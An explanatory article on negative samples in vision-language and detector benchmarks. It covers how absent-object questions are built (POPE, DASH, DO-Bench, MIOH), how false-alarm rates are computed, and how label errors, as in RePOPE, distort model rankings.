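# Negative samples in perception benchmarks: testing whether a model reports absent objects

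## What a negative sample is

A negative sample is an item in a perception test whose correct answer is that the object asked about is not there. For example, Distance-Annotated Traffic Perception Question Answering (DTPQA), a driving benchmark, pairs a photograph of a street with nobody in it with the question "Are there any people in the image?", and the correct answer is "No". Theodoridis, Brophy and colleagues (2025), in *Descriptor*, took such photographs from nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings, choosing at random among frames in which the annotators had marked no people. The same question about a street with a pedestrian in it is a positive sample, and the correct answer is "Yes".

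A perception benchmark is a fixed set of images, each with a task and a recorded correct answer. It measures how well a model registers what an image contains, apart from how well the model reasons about it. The two kinds of model relevant here are vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and answer in text, and detectors, which draw boxes around objects and give each box a confidence score. The user of a detector discards the boxes that score below a threshold. An open-vocabulary detector draws boxes or masks around whatever a text phrase names, so a user can ask it for a "fire hydrant" or a "drain hole" without retraining it.

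Whatever the model, a question about a single object can turn out in four ways:

| | Model reports the object | Model does not report the object |
|---|---|---|
| **Object present (positive sample)** | Hit | Miss |
| **Object absent (negative sample)** | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The hit rate, also called recall, is the share of positive samples on which the model reports the object. The false-alarm rate is the share of negative samples on which it reports the object. Each rate uses only one row of the table, so neither can be calculated from the other. A false alarm is often called a hallucination or a hallucinated detection. In work on locating objects, the share of correct rejections is often called the "true negative rate".

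### Four forms

The simplest form of negative sample is a yes/no question about an absent object. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) used the template "Is there a … in the image?" for every item of their benchmark, POPE, and filled the blank with the name of a present or absent object. A program can mark the answers without interpreting any prose, but a model that guesses at random is right half the time.

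The correct answer to a counting question can be zero. DTPQA includes the question "How many people are in the image?" with the options Zero, One, Two and Three, and on an empty street the right choice is Zero. In open-ended counting, false alarms also vary in size, since a model may report one absent object or forty. *Does it Really Count?* (Pacini, Ciampi and colleagues, 2026) examines models that count any kind of object a user names. Its "negative-label test" uses images containing one kind of object and prompts the model with the names of other kinds. In one example, a leading model predicted more cigarettes, which were absent, than blueberries, which were present. An earlier version of the test, in *Mind the Prompt* (2024), measures the size of such an error by dividing the model's count for the absent kind by the true count of the kind that is present. If an image holds 40 blueberries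 and the model counts 10 cigarettes, the error is 10/40, or 0.25.

Then there is the request to locate something. The model receives a description such as "the blue cup on the wooden table" and has to return a box around the cup. When there is no such cup, the correct output is no box at all. Park, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *VIRO*, write the required output *Y* for this task as

$$Y = \begin{cases} B, & \text{if the target is in the image} \\ \varnothing, & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

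where *B* is a box given by its centre, width and height, and ∅ is the empty set. The second line is an addition. As Park and colleagues point out, the conventional version of the task takes for granted that the target is in the image, which is seldom true for a robot searching a building, because most of what its camera records does not contain the thing it is looking for.

A false-premise question assumes that an absent object is present. "Is the magazine to the left or the right of the newspaper?" assumes there is a magazine, while "Is there a magazine in the image?" does not. If there is no magazine, both answers to the left-or-right question are wrong, and the model has to reject the question. According to *From Routing Signals to Selective Review* (2026), a presence question requires an explicit judgement of existence, whereas a false-premise question requires the model to notice, unprompted,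 that such a judgement is needed.

The form of the question makes a large difference to the score. In *PVFH-Bench*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) asked several kinds of question about the same 258 images. For each image they chose an object that was there, such as a newspaper, and a similar-looking one that was not, such as a magazine. They tested ten VLMs, and tested five of them again in a mode that writes out reasoning before the answer. Averaged over all these runs, the models were right 97.36% of the time when asked whether the present object was there, and 77.78% of the time when asked whether the absent look-alike was there. When the question presupposed that the look-alike was there, accuracy fell to 43.51%. The images and object pairs were the same for every kind of question, so harder images cannot explain the drop. A false-alarm rate therefore depends on both the model and the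 form of the question, and a low rate on yes/no questions does not imply a low rate on other forms.

### Why positive samples are not enough

If a test contains only positive samples, the correct answer is always "yes", so a model that always answers "yes" scores 100% without using the image. The test cannot distinguish this model from one with perfect perception, because false alarms can occur only when the object is absent.

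At least one real model has come very close to always answering "yes". Li and colleagues tested MultiModal-GPT, a 2023 VLM, on three sets of questions. It answered "yes" to every question in two of the sets and to 99.97% in the third. Its recall was 100% in all three, but its accuracy was only 50% because half the questions concerned absent objects.

When a model is asked to locate an object, always returning a box is the equivalent of always answering "yes". Some methods generate a pool of candidate boxes and then select the one that best fits the description, so they cannot return nothing. Park and colleagues ran three of these methods, and all three scored 0% on absent targets. On present targets, in a test set whose descriptions refer to people, the same three placed the box correctly in 47.0% to 66.5% of cases. A conventional test would have recorded only the results on present targets.

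General-purpose VLMs can return an empty answer when the target is absent, but they often return a box instead. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a large VLM, located 94.7% of the present targets in that comparison and rejected 3.1% of the absent ones. Park and colleagues then added a sentence to the prompt telling the model to return an empty list if the object was absent. Rejections rose to 47.3%, while correct locations fell to 91.7%. Part of the failure therefore came from the original prompt, which had not said that an empty answer was allowed, but even with the added instruction the model drew boxes for more than half of the absent targets. *VLM-guided Grounding Expert for Generalised Referring Expression Comprehension* (2026) reports that two newer models, both Qwen3.5, still did substantially worse on absent targets than on single present ones, although the larger model rejected more absent targets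 than the smaller one.

In counting, the neglect of absent objects can be traced to earlier methods. Pacini and colleagues note that most counters that work from text were developed from counters that worked from examples. Users of those earlier counters drew boxes around a few specimens in the image, so the object was always present. The usual error measures came from older counters built for a single kind of object, and they compare the predicted and true counts for the object in the image. Several of the ten methods Pacini and colleagues tested did very well on those measures but still counted objects that were absent.

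A test with only negative samples fails in the opposite way, because a model that always says "no" gets everything right. In *Evaluating Small Vision-Language Models on Distance-Dependent Traffic Perception* (2025), Theodoridis and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small VLM, answered "No" to the pedestrian question almost regardless of the image and made no errors on that question's negative samples. Its overall accuracy on the simulated images was 17.3%, compared with 50% for guessing.

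Detectors can also score well on absent objects because they miss objects that are present. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) compared models' output on original images and on versions edited to remove a part of an object, such as a drain hole. The VLMs often reported the removed part as visible. The detector YOLOE almost never did, but it also often failed to find the part in the original images. Even with the confidence threshold lowered to 0.01, so that nearly any candidate box would count, it found the part in only about 70% of the originals.

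Li and colleagues say that in driving, hallucinated objects could lead to wrong decisions and serious accidents. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026) reports that false alarms were the main error when VLMs judged whether construction workers were in danger of being struck. Making a model more likely to report something tends to reduce misses but add false alarms, so anyone adjusting a system for such uses needs to check both error rates.

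### From captions to direct questions

The first widely used measure of false alarms in image description involved no questions about absent objects. In 2018, captioning models, which write a sentence about an image, were usually scored on how closely their sentences resembled ones people had written. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) showed that this method could reward an error. For a picture of a woman on a cell phone, one model wrote that she was sitting on a bench, although there was no bench. Its caption scored 0.87 on CIDEr, a standard similarity measure, while another model's nearly identical caption without the bench scored 0.54.

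Their remedy was CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which has two versions:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{number of hallucinated objects}}{\text{number of all objects mentioned}}$$

$$\text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{number of sentences with a hallucinated object}}{\text{number of all sentences}}$$

The bench caption mentions a person, a cell phone and a bench. One of these three objects is hallucinated, so the caption's CHAIR_i is 1/3. Its CHAIR_s is 1 because its only sentence contains a hallucinated object.

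Rohrbach and colleagues counted only the 80 kinds of object labelled in MSCOCO, a large public set of everyday photographs. Their program split each caption into words, made the words singular and used a list of synonyms to map them to the 80 kinds, so that "player" became "person". A special rule stopped "hot dog" from counting as a dog. They combined the MSCOCO labels with the objects named in human captions to decide what was in each image, because each source had gaps. The labels covered dining tables but not coffee tables, which people also call tables, and people leave many objects out of a caption. With either source alone, the program marked some correct mentions as hallucinations. On the main test set, between 7.4% and 17.7% of captions named an absent object, depending on the model.

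In the terms of the table above, CHAIR_i is false alarms divided by false alarms plus hits. *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (2022) interprets it as the probability that an object the model mentions is a hallucination. It differs from a false-alarm rate, which divides false alarms by false alarms plus correct rejections. CHAIR_i also ignores misses, which Rohrbach and colleagues left out because a caption is a summary and need not list everything. A model can therefore lower its score by mentioning only obvious objects.

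That became a practical problem with the arrival of VLMs whose output length depends on the prompt. In 2023 Li and colleagues computed CHAIR for five VLMs under two instructions that mean nearly the same thing, "Generate a short caption of the image" and "Provide a brief description of the given image". From the first instruction to the second, LLaVA's CHAIR_i rose from 10.5% to 18.8%, the share of its captions with at least one hallucinated object rose from 32.7% to 62.7%, and its average caption length rose from 64 words to 91. The order of the models changed too. LLaVA did slightly better than MultiModal-GPT under the first instruction (10.5% against 11.1%) and slightly worse under the second (18.8% against 18.2%). InstructBLIP wrote about eight words under either instruction, and its scores barely changed.

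Li and colleagues proposed direct questions about named objects instead, and argued that these give steadier results. Their evidence for this is weaker than it looks. They tried four wordings of each kind of prompt on LLaVA. CHAIR_i had a standard deviation of 3.22 points around a mean of 13.88, while the F1 score on the direct questions, which combines precision and recall, had a standard deviation of only 0.78 around a mean of 67.43. But a model that says "yes" to every question in a test that is half negative samples gets an F1 score of 66.67, and LLaVA said "yes" about 95% of the time under the first wording. The F1 score probably varied so little largely because LLaVA gave the same answer to nearly every question. Other models have been sensitive to the wording of direct questions. When Theodoridis and colleagues changed the opening of their question about pedestrians on the road from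 "Are there" to "Do you see" and added the word "currently", the accuracy of one small VLM, DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny, fell by 33.2 percentage points.

Researchers still use CHAIR, with the prompt held fixed. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026), for example, uses a single prompt asking for a detailed description and caps the output at 512 tokens (word fragments). Fixing the prompt makes scores comparable between models within a study, but not with scores from a study that used a different prompt.

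The stronger argument for direct questions is that they require an answer about whichever absent object the test writer chooses. A caption reveals a false alarm only if the model happens to mention an absent object. If the caption doesn't mention a bench, the model may have classified it as absent, or there may simply have been no reason to mention it.

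## How the absent object is chosen

Almost every kind of object is absent from any given photograph, so the writer of a negative sample has many to choose from, and the choice greatly affects difficulty. A model that never reports a zebra in a kitchen may still report a frying pan that is not there. A hard negative is an absent object chosen because the model is likely to report it.

### POPE's three rules

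The yes/no benchmark POPE uses three rules for choosing absent objects. To build it, Li and colleagues drew 500 images at random from the MSCOCO images with more than three labelled objects, and wrote six questions for each. Three questions ask about objects on the image's label list. The other three ask about kinds of object that are not on it, and the rules apply only to these:

- Random sampling draws three absent kinds at random.
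- Popular sampling ranks all kinds by their frequency in the whole collection and takes the first three that the image lacks.
- Adversarial sampling ranks all kinds by how often they appear together with the objects in this image, and again takes the first three that the image lacks.

Each rule gives 1,500 negative samples, set against 1,500 positive ones.

The example below uses invented rankings and an invented photograph labelled with a dining table, a chair, a pizza and a fork.

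| Rule | Start of the ranking | Absent objects in the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Random | (none) | zebra, snowboard, toilet |
| Popular | person, chair, car, dining table, book | person, car, book |
| Adversarial | person, chair, cup, knife | person, cup, knife |

Popular sampling skips the chair and the dining table because they are in the photograph. The person is chosen under two rules, which can easily happen because a very common object also appears alongside most other objects.

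The models Li and colleagues tested in 2023 are long out of date, but the pattern in their accuracy is the reason later benchmarks copied the idea of hard negatives:

| Model | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 88.73% | 81.37% | 74.37% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 77.83% | 68.30% | 66.60% |
| LLaVA | 54.43% | 52.43% | 50.77% |
| mPLUG-Owl | 53.30% | 50.63% | 50.67% |
| MultiModal-GPT | 50.03% | 50.00% | 50.00% |

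InstructBLIP scored 14 points lower on the adversarial questions than on the random ones. Its recall stayed between 93.3% and 93.9%, so nearly all of the drop came from questions about absent objects. The three lowest-scoring models answered "yes" to nearly every question, so harder absent objects could hardly lower their scores.

The ordering also held on other photographs. Li and colleagues used SEEM, an automatic segmentation tool, to find the objects in two other image collections, and applied the same three rules. InstructBLIP's accuracy fell from 85.77% to 65.46% on one collection and from 83.90% to 64.30% on the other. When they replaced the human labels on MSCOCO with SEEM's, its adversarial accuracy dropped about 12 points to 62.53%. Li and colleagues attributed such gaps to SEEM's finer division of the image. Another possible reason is that an object SEEM overlooks can be used as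 a negative sample even though the correct answer is "Yes".

### Frequency and co-occurrence as causes

Li and colleagues designed the rules after studying which objects VLMs hallucinate in captions. Developers had fine-tuned these VLMs on instructions built mostly from MSCOCO, where a few kinds of object make up much of the data, so Li and colleagues hypothesized that the models hallucinate objects that are frequent there. They also hypothesized that the models hallucinate objects that usually appear with those in the image, such as a keyboard beside a laptop.

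To measure the first effect they used a hit ratio:

$$\text{HR}_A@k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\text{Hit}@k(i)}{\text{Hallucinated}(i)}$$

Here *n* is the number of images, Hallucinated(*i*) is the number of objects the model hallucinated in image *i*, and Hit@*k*(*i*) is the number of those that are among the *k* most frequent kinds in MSCOCO. If a caption includes a hallucinated chair and a hallucinated vase, and only the chair is in the top ten, that image contributes 1/2. For *k* = 10, the four VLMs scored between 0.42 and 0.55, so roughly half of the hallucinated objects belonged to ten of the 80 kinds.

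The second ratio has the same form but counts the types of object that most often appear with a particular object. In images with a dining table, 56% to 66% of the hallucinated objects were among the ten that most often appear with one. In images with a car, the range was 60% to 76%.

These are correlations, since nobody retrained a model on data with different frequencies to see whether its hallucinations changed. The two explanations are hard to separate, because common objects also tend to appear often alongside other objects. Annotators can also easily overlook a common object in the background, and a model that mentions it then appears to have hallucinated it. Still, both hypotheses predict the drop in accuracy from random to adversarial questions, and the models' answers mostly agreed with their captions. InstructBLIP's captions mentioned none of the 1,303 objects about which it answered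 "No", and MiniGPT-4's mentioned five of 1,445.

A later study, *DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025), seems at first to contradict the finding on frequency. It searched a web-scale image collection for pictures that lack a named object but still lead a VLM to answer "yes" when asked about it. The objects were grouped by how often they appear in OpenImages, a large labelled dataset. For the VLM PaliGemma, the search found an average of 506 such images per object in the rarest group, and these images became harder to find as objects became more common. Two LLaVA-NeXT models showed the same trend.

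The two studies measure different things. A caption contains the objects a model mentions unprompted, and a model seldom mentions a ptarmigan (a mountain bird). Answering a direct question about a ptarmigan requires having learned what one looks like, and the model may have learned only that the word is associated with mountains. A model therefore seems more likely to add an absent object to a caption if the object is common, but more likely to wrongly confirm its presence in answer to a direct question if it is rare. POPE cannot test the effect of rarity because MSCOCO's 80 object categories are all everyday things.

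### POPE after two years

By early 2025, most models scored about the same on POPE. Augustin and colleagues list accuracies for 18 VLMs, 16 of which scored between 87.2% and 90.8%. In the InternVL2.5 family, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 90.6% and the 78-billion-parameter model 90.8%. The two scores outside the range are doubtful. Ovis2-8B is listed at 94.9%, but the paper gives the same figure for the model's share of correct rejections alone, so it may be a copying error. GPT-4o-mini scored 84.2%, but it gave a valid reply for only 77.5% of the images.

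The same 16 models ranged from 53.7% to 77.5% on the harder benchmark that Augustin and colleagues built from their search results. GPT-4o-mini, last on POPE, came first there with 86.3%. So the models still differed in how they handled absent objects, but POPE no longer showed the differences, partly because many of the remaining "errors" on POPE are errors in its labels. The scores of stronger models released since then are unlikely to spread out again on a test with so little room for improvement.

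### Objects that people would expect

POPE's adversarial rule uses counts to identify tempting objects, whereas *AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses human judgement. The benchmark covers both free description and yes/no questions about existence, attributes and relations, and needs no language model to mark the answers. *Attention Reallocation* (2025) reports that AMBER has 1,004 samples and scores free descriptions partly with a measure called Cog, which compares the objects a model mentions with a list, compiled by people, of objects likely to be hallucinated. Unlike CHAIR, which treats every hallucinated object alike, Cog singles out those that a person might also have assumed were there.

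CHAIR and Cog scores on AMBER have tended to fall together. Nam and Jeong (2026), in *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs*, trained LLaVA-1.5-7B to prefer descriptions better supported by the image. The model's CHAIR score fell from 7.9 to 1.8, and its Cog score from 4.3 to 0.6. AMBER's yes/no questions about whether an object is present had become easy by 2025. In tests by Augustin and colleagues, PaliGemma answered 93.2% of them correctly but rejected only 26.4% of the absent objects in their own benchmark.

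### Removing a typical object

An ordinary photograph can't show whether the model would have answered differently had the object been there. *DO-Bench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by editing images. It uses 124 everyday scenes made with the image generator GPT-image-1.5, each containing one object that is out of place in the scene, off-centre and among other things. Wang and colleagues then used the same generator to remove an object typical of the scene, changing only that region. The images before and after the edit are meant to differ only in whether the typical object is present. Five annotators checked every image and edit.

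Each scene gives ten items. Four ask about the removed object and are negative samples. The other six ask about the out-of-place object, four using the same image and two using closer crops of it. This gives 496 negative and 744 positive samples in total. The four same-image questions about each object put increasing pressure on the model through their text. The first is asked alone, and the others follow a claim that begins with "I suspect", "I believe" or "I am certain". The claim is false in each case, saying that the out-of-place object is absent or that the removed object is present.

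A score called PriorRobust summarises the resistance to this pressure:

$$\text{PriorRobust} = 100\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(A + B)\right)$$

*A* is the model's average miss rate on the present object across the four levels, computed as the area under the curve and scaled to run from 0 to 1. *B* is the average false-alarm rate on the removed object, computed the same way. A model that always answers "no" has *A* = 1 and *B* = 0 and scores 50, as does a model that always answers "yes". LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 21.78 and InstructBLIP-7B 8.39. Scores that far below 50 mean these models mostly agreed with the user's false statement. Gemini 3 Flash scored 91.45, GPT-5.2 84.64 and Claude Opus 4.6 81.45.

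The overall accuracies of those last three were 88.53%, 85.66% and 85.22%. Misses were a larger problem than false alarms for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.2, for example, had a precision of 97.56% but a recall of only 80.51%. The figures for some of the larger models are slightly inconsistent. With 744 positive and 496 negative samples, GPT-5.2's precision and recall imply an accuracy of 87.1%, so its results are accurate to within a point or two. The figures for Qwen2.5-VL-7B are consistent, and they imply about 11 false alarms in the 496 negative samples and 413 misses in the 744 positive ones. Removing a typical object rarely led that model to report it, even when a user insisted that the object was there.

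A weakness of DO-Bench is that it never asks about the typical object in the unedited image. If a model answers "No" about a removed kettle, it may have detected the kettle's absence, or it may be unable to recognise that kettle even when it is present. The positive samples do not settle this, because they concern a different, out-of-place object that is deliberately hard to spot. Asking the same question about the image before and after editing, as MissingBench-Verified does, can distinguish these cases.

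Editing also leaves traces, and a model might react to a smudge where the object used to be. Wang and colleagues scored the strength of visible traces in each image and compared it with the number of false alarms for ten models. The correlations ranged from −0.17 to 0.04, and none was statistically significant. Wang and colleagues also repeated the procedure on 50 real photographs and found the same trends. Neither check rules out subtler oddities, such as a scene that no longer makes sense without the object. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation for the first check.

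### Several images at once

MIOH extends hard negatives to questions about sets of images. In *Fine-Grained Multi-Image Object Hallucination Benchmark*, Min, Kim and colleagues (2026) choose these negatives in two ways. The first refines POPE's adversarial rule. They use MSCOCO's training images to estimate the probability that an image contains object A given that it contains object B, then look for images that contain B but not A. The second uses CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. For example, they compare an image that lacks a frying pan with "A photo of frying pan" and keep it if the match is unexpectedly close. This can pick up resemblances unrelated to which objects appear together.

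Their program generated over 26,000 questions, three annotators reviewed each one, and about 20,000 remained. The published benchmark is a balanced sample of 3,484 questions across 11,732 images, covering existence, counting, attributes and position. Averaged over 29 models, accuracy on existence questions was 62.4% for easy items and 51.9% for hard negatives. GPT-5 reached 88.6% on the hard negatives and Gemini 2.5 Pro 81.5%. On counting questions, models scored slightly higher on hard negatives than on easy items (29.5% against 24.3%). Min and colleagues attribute this to a floor effect, since most models were close to guessing on both.

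These accuracies cannot be turned into false-alarm rates because the questions are multiple-choice, and many ask which image contains the object. A wrong answer to such a question can combine a false alarm on one image with a miss on another.

More images also mean more chances for a false alarm. If a model wrongly reports a frying pan in 5% of kitchens without one, and its errors are independent, then the chance of at least one false alarm in eight such images is

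$$1 - 0.95^8 \approx 0.34$$

Min and colleagues tested whether this accumulation explains all the errors. They asked models whether any image in a set contained the object, then asked about each image separately and combined the answers. Every model tested did better with the separate questions, even though errors accumulate across those too, so seeing several images at once caused additional errors. With eight images, average accuracy on existence questions was only 30.0%.

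### Searching for images that fool a model

POPE starts with an image and chooses an object to ask about, while DASH, a four-step method from Augustin and colleagues, starts with an object and searches for an image. DASH covers 380 objects and uses the question "Can you see a … in this image?"

1. A language model writes 50 descriptions of scenes that suggest the object but do not contain it. For a fire engine, one might describe a fire station with bright red doors.
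2. One version of DASH uses the descriptions directly as search queries. Another feeds them to an image generator and adjusts the generator's input until the resulting picture fools the VLM. The picture then becomes the query.
3. The program retrieves 20 real images per query from ReLAION-5B, a collection of billions of web images. It discards those in which a detector, OWLv2, finds the object with a confidence above 0.1, and keeps those for which the VLM answers "yes".
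4. For each image kept, it retrieves 50 similar ones, filters them in the same way, and sorts the survivors into clusters.

The last step distinguishes systematic errors from chance ones. A model may get one odd photograph wrong by chance, but errors on a cluster of similar photographs suggest a systematic problem.

In the second step, the adjustment minimises

$$L = -\log p_{\text{VLM}}(\text{"Yes"}) - \log\left(1 - p_{\text{det}}\right)$$

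where the first probability is the VLM's for answering "Yes" and *p*_det is the detector's confidence that the object is in the picture. The first term shrinks as the VLM becomes surer of a "yes". The second grows if the detector finds the object, and without it the easiest way to get a "yes" would be to draw the object.

Augustin and colleagues ran DASH on PaliGemma and two versions of LLaVA-NeXT and found about 950,000 images in more than 19,000 clusters. For every model, the version of DASH that uses generated pictures found more images than the version that uses text (221,700 against 99,300 for PaliGemma). Because DASH used no human labels, they checked a sample of the PaliGemma results by eye. The supposedly absent object was present in 5.2% of the sampled images, and another 7.8% were ambiguous.

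Many of the clusters fit the co-occurrence explanation. PaliGemma reported fireboats in pictures of water cannons and ptarmigans in pictures of mountainsides. Other clusters do not fit, such as leopards reported in pictures of beads and sausages in pictures of baobab trees. Augustin and colleagues suggest that "leopard beads", which have a leopard pattern, may explain the leopard reports. Choosing by object counts would never have produced a baobab as the hard negative for a sausage. Searching a smaller collection would not have found it either. When Augustin and colleagues looked up the nearest matches to such images in MSCOCO and in Objects365, which has 1.7 million images, the model did not report the absent object in any of the matches.

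They built a benchmark, DASH-B, from these results. They kept only images in which two stronger VLMs, Qwen2-VL-72B and Llama 3.2-VL-11B, also wrongly reported the object, and had two people confirm that it was absent. This left 1,341 negative samples for 70 objects. They added an equal number of Flickr photographs that clearly show the same objects.

| Model | Correct rejections, POPE | Correct rejections, DASH-B | Hit rate, DASH-B |
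|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma 2 (3B) | 97.3% | 40.9% | 96.8% |
| Ovis2-8B | 94.9% | 44.8% | 98.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 95.8% | 60.1% | 90.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 92.7% (valid replies only) | 76.7% | 95.7% |

DASH-B's positive and negative samples match in number and in object, but not in difficulty. The negative samples have already led two strong models to report the absent object, while the positive samples show the object plainly. A model that answers every positive sample correctly can still miss small or half-hidden objects, and DASH-B would not detect that.

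Hard negatives found in this way are also useful as training data. Augustin and colleagues fine-tuned PaliGemma on DASH images with the answer "No", mixed with images that did contain the objects. On clusters held out of training, its accuracy rose from 0% to 77.7%, but its hit rate on ordinary labelled photographs fell from 81.1% to 76.0%. They suspected the hit rate fell because their positive training images showed the objects too prominently. After they replaced some of these images with more typical photographs, the hit rate rose to 85.1%, but accuracy on the held-out clusters was only 57.6%.

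### What an error rate on hard negatives measures

Random sampling is a poor way to find rare failures. If one absent-object question in 10,000 triggers a particular false alarm, a test with 500 random negative samples has about a 5% chance of including any such question, while a targeted search like DASH can collect hundreds of them.

The resulting error rate depends on how the test writer searched. LLaVA-OneVision, which played no part in building DASH-B, gave false alarms on 4.2% of POPE's negative samples and 39.9% of DASH-B's. Qwen2-VL-72B must fail on every negative sample in DASH-B, because Augustin and colleagues kept only images that had fooled it. Before that selection, Qwen2-VL-72B gave false alarms on only about 18% of the images that DASH had found for the other three models. None of these figures measures how often either model would report absent objects in ordinary scenes.

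That rate depends on how common the hard cases are. If a share *h* of the absent-object questions in use are hard, the overall false-alarm rate is

$$f = h \cdot f_{\text{hard}} + (1 - h) \cdot f_{\text{other}}$$

With a rate of 39.9% for the hard questions and an assumed 4.2% for the others, *f* is about 4.6% if 1% of questions are hard and about 14.9% if 30% are. A benchmark of hard negatives measures only *f*_hard, not *h*, the share of questions that are hard.

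Comparisons between models also need care, because images selected to fool one VLM are likely to be harder for closely related models than for a model with different training. Results also depend on how the question is worded. Augustin and colleagues tried 11 wordings on the images they had found, and the two LLaVA-NeXT models still answered "yes" about 80% of the time on average. PaliGemma answered "yes" only 31% of the time when the question was "Is … in the image?", which resembles one from its training, so some of its hard negatives were hard mainly because of the phrasing used in the search.

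POPE's random questions do not estimate how often a model reports absent objects in ordinary scenes either. A zebra is as likely to be selected as a chair, even for a kitchen scene, where people would seldom ask about a zebra. A benchmark can get a closer estimate by fixing a question that matters in use and drawing images at random from those without the object, as DTPQA does with its question about pedestrians.

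## Negative samples with wrong labels

To draw images at random from those without an object, a test writer has to know which images lack it, and usually relies on the annotations of an existing dataset. An object can be missing from the annotations because it is absent from the image, because the annotator overlooked it, or because the dataset does not cover that kind of object. If the test writer treats "not annotated" as "absent", any object that was overlooked or that the dataset does not cover becomes a negative sample with the recorded answer "No", even though the object is in the image.

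Labelling an object as absent takes more work than labelling it as present. An annotator can confirm that a photograph contains a carrot by finding one, but has to search the whole photograph to confirm that it contains none. The work grows with the number of kinds of object. For *LVIS*, Gupta, Dollár and Girshick (2019) planned a dataset of 164,000 images and more than 1,000 kinds of object, so checking every kind in every image would have taken at least 164 million judgements. They decided against checking them all because of the workload and because many of the judgements would have been ambiguous.

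The names annotators choose also cause errors. If they label a toy deer only as "toy", the scoring program counts a detector's correct report of a deer as a false alarm. The same happens when the label is "backpack" and the detector outputs "rucksack".

### The effect on the false-alarm rate

Suppose that a share *m* of a test's negative samples do contain the object. On the remaining share, 1 − *m*, the model reports the object at its true false-alarm rate *F*. On the mislabelled share it reports the object at its hit rate *H*, and the scoring program counts each of these correct reports as a false alarm. The measured false-alarm rate is therefore

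$$F_{\text{measured}} = (1-m)F + mH$$

The table applies this to two invented models with the same true false-alarm rate, on a test where 5% of the negative samples are mislabelled.

| | True false-alarm rate | Hit rate | Real false alarms | Correct reports counted as false alarms | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1% | 90% | 0.95% | 4.50% | 5.45% |
| Model B | 1% | 40% | 0.95% | 2.00% | 2.95% |

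Model A has better perception but a worse score. Its score would still be worse if it never reported an absent object, because the mislabelled items alone would give it a measured false-alarm rate of 4.5%. A model with perfect perception would have a measured rate of exactly *m*, the share of negative samples that are mislabelled, which is 5% here.

Labelling errors can thus reverse the order of two models. If A truly gives fewer false alarms than B but has a higher hit rate, A measures worse whenever

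$$\frac{F_B - F_A}{H_A - H_B} < \frac{m}{1-m}$$

If 5% of negative samples are mislabelled (*m* = 5%) and two models' hit rates differ by 50 points, any true advantage in false-alarm rate smaller than about 2.6 points disappears. The problem grows as models improve, because real false alarms become rarer while the number of mislabelled items stays the same.

*H* in the formula is the model's hit rate on the objects that annotators overlooked. These objects tend to be small, distant or half hidden, so the model probably finds a smaller share of them than of the objects in ordinary positive samples. Using a published hit rate for *H* will therefore probably overstate the effect of the wrong labels.

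Positive samples can have wrong labels as well. If a share *p* of them do not contain the object, the measured hit rate is (1 − *p*)*H* + *pF*, where *H* is the hit rate on the correctly labeled images and *F* is the false-alarm rate on the mislabeled ones. A model with perfect perception would have a measured hit rate of 1 − *p*, because its correct "no" answers on the mislabeled images count as misses.

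### POPE relabelled

POPE takes its answers from MSCOCO, whose annotators were supposed to mark all 80 kinds of object in every image. Its label errors should therefore come from oversights and disagreements about names, not from objects that nobody looked for. For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people relabel the questions on all 500 images by consensus as "yes", "no" or "ambiguous".

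| POPE's questions | New label "yes" | New label "no" | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answer "yes" | 76.9% | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| Original answer "no", random | 0.3% | 98.4% | 1.3% |
| Original answer "no", popular | 2.6% | 93.0% | 4.4% |
| Original answer "no", adversarial | 2.2% | 90.5% | 7.3% |

Across the three sets, 1.7% of the "no" labels were wrong, compared with 9.3% of the "yes" labels. Negative labels therefore need not be wrong more often, even though absence takes more work to establish. Most of the 80 kinds of object are absent from any one photograph, and a kind drawn at random is rarely one that an annotator overlooked. A "no" label is more likely to be wrong when the object is common or usually appears with others in the image, so selecting such objects to make negative samples harder also makes their labels less reliable.

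In the wrong "no" labels, annotators had missed objects such as people in the background or behind glass, chairs behind a tennis player, and a thin strip of carrot in coleslaw. The wrong "yes" labels mostly came from similar or related objects, such as a scooter labelled as a motorcycle or parsley labelled as broccoli. Many ambiguous cases depended on definitions, such as whether a teddy bear is a bear.

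Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels, removed the ambiguous questions and rescored 17 VLMs. On the random questions, most of the models gave nearly twice as many false alarms as before. InternVL2.5-8B went from 48 in 1,500 negative samples (3.2%) to 101 in 1,615 (6.3%). About 140 questions had moved from "yes" to "no", and these are hard negatives, such as a question about a motorcycle paired with a photograph of a scooter. The adversarial set gained the same negatives, but the correction also removed about 33 negative samples that contained the object and 110 ambiguous ones. InternVL2.5-8B's false-alarm rate on that set fell from 23.1% to 20.2%, so the original labels had overstated its rate on these hard questions, while understating it on the easy random ones.

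The ranking by F1 score, POPE's main measure, changed a great deal. The table gives averages over the three sets for five of the 17 models.

| Model | "Yes" answers, original test | F1, original labels | F1, corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 54.0% | 90.1% (1st) | 91.3% (10th) |
| Ovis2-4B | 46.0% | 89.9% (3rd) | 94.2% (1st) |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 52.8% | 89.7% (4th) | 91.1% (12th) |
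| InternVL2.5-78B | 43.7% | 88.7% (12th) | 94.1% (2nd) |
| PaliGemma 2 (3B) | 41.2% | 87.4% (14th) | 92.9% (4th) |

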